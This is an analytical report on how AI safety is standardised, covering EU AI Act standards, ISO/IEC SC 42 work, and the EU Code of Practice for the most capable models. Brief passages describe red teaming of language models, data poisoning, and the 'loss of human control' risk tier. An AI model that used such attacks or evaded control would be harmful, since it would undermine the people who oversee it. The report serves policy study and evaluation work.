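There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold in the standard. The same standard has to cover exam grading, border checks and hiring, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. A committee might also choose a lax threshold, which companies would then treat as a target. The Act also leaves much of this judgment to providers. Article 9 requires them to test their systems against predefined thresholds but does not specify what those thresholds should be.

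Providers have a commercial interest in the answer. Employers buy the hiring software, while the applicants who bear the risk have no say. Medical devices, which ISO 14971 covers, are under more outside control because other standards set limits for many kinds of device and an independent body reviews the riskier ones. Hiring software does not get this kind of outside review.

The draft does restrict what a provider can choose. Top management must have a policy for setting the criteria, and the criteria must be objective. One annex discusses what evidence can support them and another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, though neither annex is binding. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If most hiring software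 eventually meets a certain standard of fairness, a provider whose product falls far below it will find its criteria hard to defend. This requirement will help less with new kinds of system, for which there is no agreed good practice yet.

### What a hiring-software provider would do

To see roughly how the draft's process would work, suppose a company sells software that scores applicants for warehouse jobs, and recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications.

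The provider first describes the intended purpose, which is to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. It also has to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. For example, a busy recruiter might reject everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications, or use the software to hire managers, which nobody has tested it for.

The provider then sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It might decide that qualified women must reach the shortlist at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. It would need similar criteria for other groups, such as older or disabled applicants, and a way to judge the overall risk that remains.

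Next comes the risk analysis. The software learned from past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. Women who took long parental leave could therefore miss the shortlist and lose a job they were qualified for. To estimate how often this happens, the provider tests the software on old applications from 2,000 qualified men and 2,000 qualified women. It shortlists 600 of the men (30%) and 480 of the women (24%):

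24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

This is below 0.90, so the provider has to reduce the risk. Under the Act, it should change the design where feasible before relying on warnings or training. The provider stops the software from using employment gaps, retrains it and repeats the test. The software now shortlists 560 women (28%) and still shortlists 600 men, a ratio of 0.93. The provider also tells recruiters in a notice not to reject people on the score alone, and checks whether the design change has made the results worse for any other group.

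The provider records all of this in a *risk management file*. After release, it collects information from its customers and reviews whether the risks are still acceptable. If employers start using the software for office jobs, for instance, the old test results may no longer be much use for judging the risks.

Suppose a competitor has software with the same test results as the first version, but sets its criterion at 75%. The software scores 80%, so it passes and the competitor changes nothing. In the competitor's test, 120 fewer women than men reached the shortlist, even though the two groups were the same size and everyone was qualified. Both companies have an objective criterion, a test and a complete file.

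The competitor could still be challenged, because EU discrimination law applies and an authority could ask why the company considers 75% acceptable. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. EU law has no equivalent figure, but the American one would make 75% hard to justify as good practice. The file has to contain the company's criterion and its test results, which would make the authority's job easier. Without it, a regulator might never learn that the company knew about the gap.

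But someone has to ask for the file, because the provider assesses its own hiring software and no outside body needs to read the file before the software goes on sale. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Such fines are enough to worry most providers if national authorities have the staff to inspect them.

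The draft would therefore probably help job applicants most when nobody has ever tested the employer's software for bias. It would help less when the provider runs the tests and decides to tolerate bad results.

The draft incorporates requirements from prEN 18229-1, a separate draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so providers need both to follow it fully. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286, it described risk management, cybersecurity and logging as parts of the wider set of standards that would support the Act.

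### Who writes them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, examined the membership of JTC 21 in January 2025. Of the 143 members it counted, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% came from civil society. The group argued that large technology companies in particular had too much influence.

The European Commission points to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Its results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both this figure and the Observatory's could be correct, because an independent consultant might count as an independent in the questionnaire but as a consultancy in the Observatory's figures, and the questionnaire covers only the people who answered it. The results are on an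 internal platform, so the public cannot check them.

The Commission also says that industry has to play a central role, because writing these standards requires technical expertise and companies are their main users. This argument is weaker for value judgments than for technical questions. An engineer at a software company probably knows best how to measure the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, but has no special authority on how large a gap society should tolerate. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the Observatory, objected that the EU was for the first time using standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights and fairness. Draft EN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk open, so the individual company decides it instead of the committee.

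The number of participants is also a poor measure of who does the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group that hosts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has led the inclusiveness group since it began in 2023. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and smaller groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, also take part. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly just follows the work.

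The EU helps fund ANEC and ETUC, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these have to cover all their standards work, not just AI. These organisations also have no vote when a draft reaches the national members, so to stop a weak text they have to persuade national delegations one by one.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Outsiders cannot easily find out who argued for what. CEN-CENELEC does not release its working documents, and its internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. When the Observatory asked for the employers' names in 2025, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

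The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle and points to CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, which participants must respect. When participants share information that is not in the official minutes, the code forbids them to reveal who else attended, or whom those attendees work for, without permission. Rules like this can make it easier for people to speak frankly and change their minds, but they also make it harder to notice when several experts in a working group represent the same interest.

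In July 2025, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose experts' employers, have consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

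One of her questions was about an earlier statement by the Commission that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted this responsibility and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on matters including who took part.

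The Commission rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone working for an AI provider and deprive JTC 21 of much of its expertise. This is a convincing objection to copying all the rules, but publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. That concern makes sense for drafts, since the national bodies sell standards, but it is much weaker for a list of employers, which nobody is likely to buy.

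According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

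The Ombudswoman gave some support to the Observatory's complaint about secrecy, but not to its claim that the Commission had failed in its duties. She cannot order the Commission to act, and the Commission says the standards bodies are responsible for their own internal procedures.

### Free access, but only to finished standards

The public has a stronger right to read the standards once they are finished. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were protected by copyright, and the EU's General Court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

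The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling in a decision that October, but getting a copy of a standard can still be slow. One group of applicants asked for a list of standards on 31 May 2024 and had to file a second application in November, which the European Commission (2025) answered the following year.

The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, because it has no legal effect before then. Anyone can therefore rely on the ruling to request EN 18286, but not the draft EN 18228. The Commission also says that it must refuse requests for minutes and experts' contributions, since disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court has not decided whether there might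 be an overriding public interest in disclosing these documents too.

The Commission's reading fits the Court's reasoning, which rested on the legal effects of finished standards. But it gives people the right to a free copy only when it is too late to influence the text. They can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, if they hear about it in time, but under the accelerated procedure JTC 21 may leave their comments for the next edition.

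### What the Commission can do about a weak standard

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard in the Official Journal, in which case following the standard brings no presumption of conformity. The Commission plans to have its AI Office review the AI standards, with support from its research service.

The reviewers will use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company or its competence. Draft EN 18228 does not fit this checklist very well, because it lets each provider choose its own criteria for acceptable risk and has a section on staff competence. But Article 9 requires a risk management process, so JTC 21 could not have written only about the product. The Commission also cited EN 18286, which is entirely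 about how a company organises its work.

Refusing to cite a standard gives the Commission little control over what the standard says. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the right procedure and matches the law. It can tell JTC 21 what is wrong and wait for a new version, but it cannot insert a stricter test itself. Waiting also becomes harder as the deadline approaches. If an unsatisfactory standard on human oversight arrived in the autumn of 2027, refusing it would leave providers without a standard just before their duties began. The Commission would be strongly tempted to cite it and hope that the next edition is better.

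National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A government that considered draft EN 18228 too lenient could use this procedure once the standard was in force, but it would have to argue that the text fails to meet the Act's requirements, not just that it would prefer a stricter text.

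The Commission's more powerful option is to adopt its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, which also give a presumption of conformity. Article 41 of the Act allows this when no suitable standard is likely to be available soon and, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or delivered standards that do not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

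Common specifications can include numerical thresholds, as the EU's do for the performance of HIV and coronavirus tests under a different law. In principle, the Commission could therefore set a maximum error rate or a minimum shortlisting ratio for hiring software, which draft EN 18228 does not do. It would need good evidence for the figure, and companies would probably complain that officials had bypassed the experts. But both hiring companies in the example would have to meet the same threshold, and one of them would have to change its product to do so.

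The Commission told the Ombudswoman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications on AI, although the standards were already late. It preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, because a competing text could have discouraged experts from finishing the standards. But it also weakens the threat of common specifications, because JTC 21's members have little reason to expect that they will lose control of the subject if their draft is weak.

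Some of the problems lie in Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law that governs how the Commission works with the standards bodies. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation, published in June 2025, found that organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms still struggle with the length and cost of standards work. The regulation already requires the standards bodies to publish their work programmes and to send drafts to the Commission on request. A revised version could also require them to publish the names of the experts' employers, so the Commission would no longer have to persuade them to do it voluntarily.

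## ISO and IEC standards for AI: management systems and first work on advanced models

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence, writes standards that any country can use. Its work is also a source for JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU's AI Act. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, before the AI Act became law. Like most of the subcommittee's work, it covers how an organisation manages AI. SC 42 has only recently started work on testing large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

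### Who runs SC 42

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members and 26 observers, a third of them developing countries, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts worked on its projects. It had published 40 documents and had another 61 in progress. By April 2026 it had published 45, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page from the online standards shop iTeh Standards.

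In the year to September 2025, SC 42 published eight documents on subjects such as data quality, bias and the auditing of AI management. None of them limits how often an AI system may fail or how much harm it may cause.

The United States has the most visible role in SC 42. ANSI, the American standards institute, runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael William Diab, has chaired the committee from the start. His current term runs through 2027. In 2025, Europeans led seven of the eleven working groups, including three led from Ireland, and China led one.

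China's market regulator announced in November 2026 that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Only 29 of these are general standards of the kind SC 42 writes, and the other 49 are for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total also seems to include unfinished work, because one example in 付's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) is a smart-city standard that has only been approved as a project.

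The same article quotes a Chinese standards official as saying that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a China-led data quality standard, as an important technical reference for checking compliance. But following the standard does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

A country that leads a project has a lot of influence over the first draft, but the text still has to win a vote. If all 49 participating members voted and no observers did, blocking a full standard would take 13 negative votes, so neither the United States nor China could do it alone.

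### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to pursue its goals. It has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can build on its existing system. An advisory group began looking into a management system standard for AI in October 2019. SC 42 approved the project a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and ISO and IEC published the standard three years and two months after that.

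The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven:

| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers, and whose needs it has to consider |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives, assess risks and choose measures against them, and plan how to assess the effects on people |
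| 7. Support | Provide staff, training, other resources and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and have top management review them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. The company sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept. It then chooses measures and compares them with an annex of 38 controls, covering subjects such as training data, information for users and dealings with suppliers. It can leave out a control if it explains why. It also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and consider the results in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on these impact assessments.

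A company that has never done any of this would have to change a lot, including listing the AI systems it uses, naming a person responsible for each and writing down what could go wrong.

### What a certificate proves

An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Roberts and Ziosi give Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the Indian IT company Infosys as examples of certified companies. Infosys and AWS announced their certificates in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. Microsoft and Google also hold certificates for some of their AI products.

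A certificate shows that the auditor found the management system to be working and to meet the standard's requirements, within a stated scope. The scope can be narrow, so a buyer has to check it. For example, AWS's first certificate covered four of its services.

The auditor looks at records and interviews staff, but does not have to test how the AI systems behave. The hiring-software company that tolerated a shortlisting ratio of 75% could probably get a certificate, because it had a criterion, a test and complete records. A certified AI developer could also release a model that helps people write malware, if it had assessed that risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

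Certifying the organisation instead of the model has a practical advantage, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed pointed out that LLMs change constantly, so a certificate for a particular model might lose its value soon after the auditor issues it.

A certificate's value also depends on the auditor. In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for bodies that audit AI management systems. The rules require auditors to have specialised knowledge of AI. Infosys, AWS and Anthropic got their certificates before then, when certifiers had only general rules for auditing management systems.

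Certification is voluntary. Roberts and Ziosi found that adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 was starting to grow, which was unusual among international AI standards. Some governments encourage its use. Singapore, for example, has adopted the standard nationally and runs an accreditation programme for it, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

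### Why it does not satisfy the AI Act

The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act because of how the standard treats risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good. In the AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose the hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants. Under the Act, the company has to consider how likely this is and how badly it would hurt them. Under ISO's definition, it could treat the same problem mainly as a threat to its own goals, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. If few applicants ever find out why they were rejected, the company faces little risk despite the substantial harm to them.

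ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on people, but a company that takes those effects into account can still decide to accept them. The standard applies to the organisation as a whole, while the AI Act's duties apply to each high-risk system. European standards bodies therefore wrote their own quality management standard, EN 18286.

The International Chamber of Commerce sees this as fragmentation. It wants regional standards to be identical to ISO and IEC ones wherever possible, because it expects slightly different requirements to raise costs for companies that sell in several regions. Those costs are real, especially for small firms, but in this case an identical text would have changed whose risks a company has to manage.

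### Risk management and functional safety

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives more detail on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, by adding sources of risk typical of AI, such as poor training data, and showing where they arise in the life of a system. It contains only guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. A company might use it to do the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

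SC 42's work on *functional safety* could lead to firmer requirements. Functional safety concerns systems that have to work correctly to prevent accidents, such as the emergency stop on a factory robot. The main standard, IEC 61508, suits software whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. That is much harder to do for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

SC 42 approved a project on the problem in April 2020 and published the result, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It covers three ways of using AI, which a factory robot can illustrate:

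- An AI camera system stops the robot when a person comes too close.
- AI controls the robot, but a conventional light barrier stops it if someone enters its area.
- Engineers use AI to help design the robot's emergency stop.

The light barrier is the easiest case, because engineers can show that it works without understanding the AI. The camera system is harder, because a worker's life may depend on the AI recognising them in an unusual position.

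ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot contain requirements. Its annexes discuss how IEC 61508 might apply to AI and give worked examples, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In April 2023, before the report was published, SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on starting a document that would contain requirements. SC 42 now shares this work with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

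The new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, as Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* shows, so it is the only part an assessor could check a product against. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three uses of AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.

SC 42 registered the project in May 2024. In 2025 it planned to hold the ballots within a year, jointly with the IEC subcommittee and JTC 21, and to publish all three parts within three years, by about September 2028. It may have to move faster under ISO's new 36-month limit, which would run out in May 2027 if counted from registration. After publication, SC 42 intends to discuss a second edition, which might become a full international standard.

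### Testing language models: ISO/IEC 42119-8

Functional safety standards help robot makers but are of little use for judging whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed, is the first SC 42 project on testing systems like chatbots. It covers AI systems that take text and produce text.

The document covers two methods. In *benchmarking*, testers give a model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers against criteria they chose beforehand, which makes it easier to compare models. In *red teaming*, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour and adapt to the model's responses, which is better for finding problems nobody anticipated.

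Developers use these methods in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. One company might report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests and another 95%, but the first may have used an easier test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks and contributes to the project, says the document will address what makes a benchmark useful.

The red teaming part covers only attacks through prompts. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, leaves out attacks such as *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. It also excludes "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts.

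The number of prompts makes a big difference. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every 1,000 relevant conversations. The chance that a test with 100 randomly chosen prompts finds nothing wrong is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 5%. A company could therefore run a small test, find no dangerous answers and report this honestly, even though thousands of users would later receive one. Red teaming works better because the testers look for weak points instead of choosing prompts at random, but its results also depend on how long they look.

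There are sensible reasons to leave such numbers out: a homework helper needs less testing than a medical chatbot, and a number that seems demanding today may look trivial once AI can run the tests cheaply. A standard without numbers could still require companies to report how many prompts they used and how they chose them, so that outsiders can judge the results. But it would not require adequate testing, and as a test method standard it would not set a maximum acceptable number of dangerous answers.

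National bodies finished voting on the proposal in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. SC 42 discussed the project at its meeting in Singapore in April 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the first stage after approval, and gave no publication date. If the 36-month limit runs from the summer of 2025, SC 42 has until about the summer of 2028. The quarter rule does not apply because the document is a technical specification.

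China's market regulator says it has worked with several other countries to develop a related guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and data poisoning. The description matches ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, which ISO/IEC proposed to national bodies in October 2024. As its title suggests, the document is meant as guidance.

### The preliminary item on AI safety

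SC 42's broadest safety project, which covers AI models, systems and applications, is also its least advanced. It is a *preliminary work item*, which BIS, the Indian standards body, describes as a study that may lead to a proposal for a new standard. SC 42 has therefore not committed to writing a standard on the subject.

James Gealy leads the study and also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of advanced AI, including how it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Before that he spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft. He also co-edits the European risk management standard, draft EN 18228.

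No timetable is public. ISO deletes preliminary items that have not become proposals within three years. If this one became a proposal in early 2027 and used the full 36 months, the standard would come out in 2030. The result might instead be guidance or a technical report, which would be quicker to agree on but contain no requirements.

SC 42 is similarly cautious about advanced AI in its long-term plans. In 2025, its working group on data planned to look within 12 months at AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" under work at least five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

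### Should standards bodies leave the newest problems to others?

Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi of the University of Oxford think bodies like SC 42 should not try to standardise the most advanced AI. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them in governments or companies, or belong to competing organisations. Their example was fairness in LLMs, such as whether a model favours men when it screens job applications. The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, but described four problems.

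Companies have little reason to adopt the standards. The interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of similar documents from industry groups and governments, and few laws or customers require a particular one.

Fairness also involves values on which countries disagree. One interviewee said a standard based on the American 80% threshold for selection ratios would be illegal to use in Britain. Committees are used to settling arguments on technical grounds and tend to agree on a proper procedure instead of deciding what is fair.

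Participation is very unequal. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts from large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some large companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, so the committees also lacked some of the people who know the newest models best.

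The fourth problem is speed. ISO projects are planned to take 18, 24 or 36 months, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Bringing in more people can slow the work further, because new participants reopen questions that the others had almost settled. The subject is also harder than it used to be, because researchers know a lot about measuring bias in software that sorts applicants into "yes" and "no" but much less about measuring it in a model that writes free text on any topic.

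Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already established, and mainly write process and management standards. Government AI safety institutes and groups such as MLCommons would develop detailed tests for "leading-edge" problems. For example, a standard would require a company to evaluate its model, and the company would use the questions in a benchmark from one of these groups.

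They oppose leaving everything to the newer groups. That approach worked for the internet, where engineers bypassed ISO and wrote their own standards, because companies needed common standards for their products to work. An AI company can sell an unsafe model without agreeing on any standard with its competitors.

Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that their example does not represent all of AI governance. They chose interviewees for variety, which is good for discovering problems but cannot show how common a view is, and they do not report how many people raised each problem. ISO funded the research. The funding does not seem to have made the conclusions flattering to ISO, though the role Roberts and Ziosi recommend for it is close to its current one.

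Fairness may also be an unusually difficult example. Governments disagree about what counts as discrimination, but hardly any want a chatbot to help someone build a biological weapon. The argument about values would be weaker there, though the argument about speed would be at least as strong, because the tests have to keep up with what the newest models can do.

### Those who want standards bodies to do more

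The ICC would give ISO and IEC standards a larger role in regulation. It suggests that governments could treat compliance with a standard as sufficient to meet a legal requirement, and that public buyers should use these standards instead of writing their own. It admits that standards often develop more slowly than AI but argues that they can still be more responsive than regulation. That argument is plausible for technical details that would otherwise need a new law. But if governments accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient, a company could meet its legal duties while setting its own level of acceptable risk.

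ISO makes a similar case in *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief for governments and national standards bodies. ISO argues that international standards turn broad principles into concrete steps and provide agreed metrics and benchmarks. SC 42 has done much more to turn principles into steps than to provide metrics and benchmarks. South Korea's standards agency paid for the brief.

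The same agency hosted the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that writes telecoms standards, organised it. They expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

The three organisations issued a joint Seoul Statement with four commitments. One is to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning AI's effects on people and institutions as well as its technical workings. Another is to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). Both respond to the complaint that standards bodies are poorly equipped for questions of value. But neither specifies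 a standard to be written or a date, and neither addresses the problem of speed.

Some standards editors are already taking on newer problems. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees was sceptical, saying that to some editors "everything looks like a nail" for ISO to hammer. The more modest proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 draws on joint tests by government AI safety institutes and leaves others to set the numbers, a division of work close to the one Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It also suggests that standards bodies can start work on newer subjects if they limit themselves to methods.

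This division creates a problem because the details determine how demanding a test is. If a standard requires companies to use a recognised benchmark, whoever writes the benchmark chooses the questions and can make them easy or hard. MLCommons can write a benchmark much faster than SC 42 because it does not have to consult 49 countries, but its members include companies whose models it tests.

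## Rules for the most capable models: codes and company frameworks instead of standards

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their developers have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

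JTC 21's standards, which are already late, do not cover these duties. Developers can instead follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in less than a year.

### Why the EU used a code

The Act lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists, mainly because time was short. The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and a European standard usually takes much longer than that to develop.

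Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission must request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", so it has some room to wait. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was putting off standards for these models to test the Code first.

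The delay is defensible. At the pace of EN 18286, the quality management standard, a standard on model evaluations requested in August 2025 would take effect around the start of 2029, and much of its content would come from experience with models no longer in use. But the delay also means that a temporary arrangement may last for years without anyone deciding that it should.

### How the experts drafted it

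The Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs from outside its staff, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. Three of the four working groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Over 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

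The chairs published three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. Lexis+, a legal information service, noted at the time that the Code was due by 2 May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said the whole process took nine months.

The drafting went quickly partly because nobody voted on the text. Participants sent in comments, the chairs decided what to do with them, and the Commission and the member states then judged whether the result was adequate. Countries or companies that disliked a clause could lobby against it but could not block the draft with a quarter of the votes.

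The chairs also assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the duties for systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules would still cover only the most advanced models.

### What following the Code proves

The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. The published chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

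The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the Commission has told signatories that it will mainly check whether they keep to the Code. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more questions about how it complies. But a signatory still has less certainty than a shop-fridge maker that follows the cited IEC standard, because the Commission could accept that the signatory followed every measure in the Code and still find that it broke the Act.

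### What the safety chapter requires

Most of the chapter describes what a developer has to do and leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much:

| Part of the chapter | What the developer has to do | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Write down how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and review this at least every 12 months | The developer |
| Risk tiers | Define measurable levels of dangerous capability and explain which risks it will accept | The developer |
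| Evaluations | Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art | Nobody sets a pass mark; the developer compares the results with its own tiers |
| Security | Decide which attackers to defend against, then take the listed precautions or equivalent ones | Partly the Code |
| Incident reports | Tell the AI Office about serious incidents | The Code, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Responsibility for risk | Assign four roles within the company | Mostly the developer, though the Code describes one arrangement that is sufficient |

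The central document is the *framework*, which lists, among other things, the developer's risk tiers and the safeguards each tier requires. The developer has to finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. The AI Office might therefore see a developer's first framework only about a week before the release.

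A *risk tier* has to be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do. For every major risk, at least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the developer decides what to do before a later model reaches it. The Code names four risks every developer has to consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

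Suppose two developers test whether their models help untrained people break into a simulated hospital network. The first sets a tier at a 10% success rate, and the second sets it at 40%. With each model, 20% of the testers succeed. The first developer has reached its tier and must add the safeguards it promised before release, while the second may be able to release its model as it is. The Code requires both to leave a safety margin, for instance to account for abilities the testers may have missed, but it doesn't say how large the margin must be.

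Draft EN 18228, the risk management standard, has the same weakness, since two providers of hiring software could choose very different criteria under it. But a provider of hiring software keeps its file until an authority asks for it, while the AI developer has to send the AI Office a *model report* that justifies its decision in detail. The AI Office would also receive reports from both developers and could ask the second why it tolerates four times as many successful attacks.

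CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to define their tiers in advance, so they cannot simply adjust their tolerance when a release is approaching. This holds only if a developer leaves its framework unchanged, and developers may update their frameworks. The second developer could move its tier from 40% to 60% if it explained the change in writing and could argue that the framework was still state of the art. The rule is still useful because it makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly.

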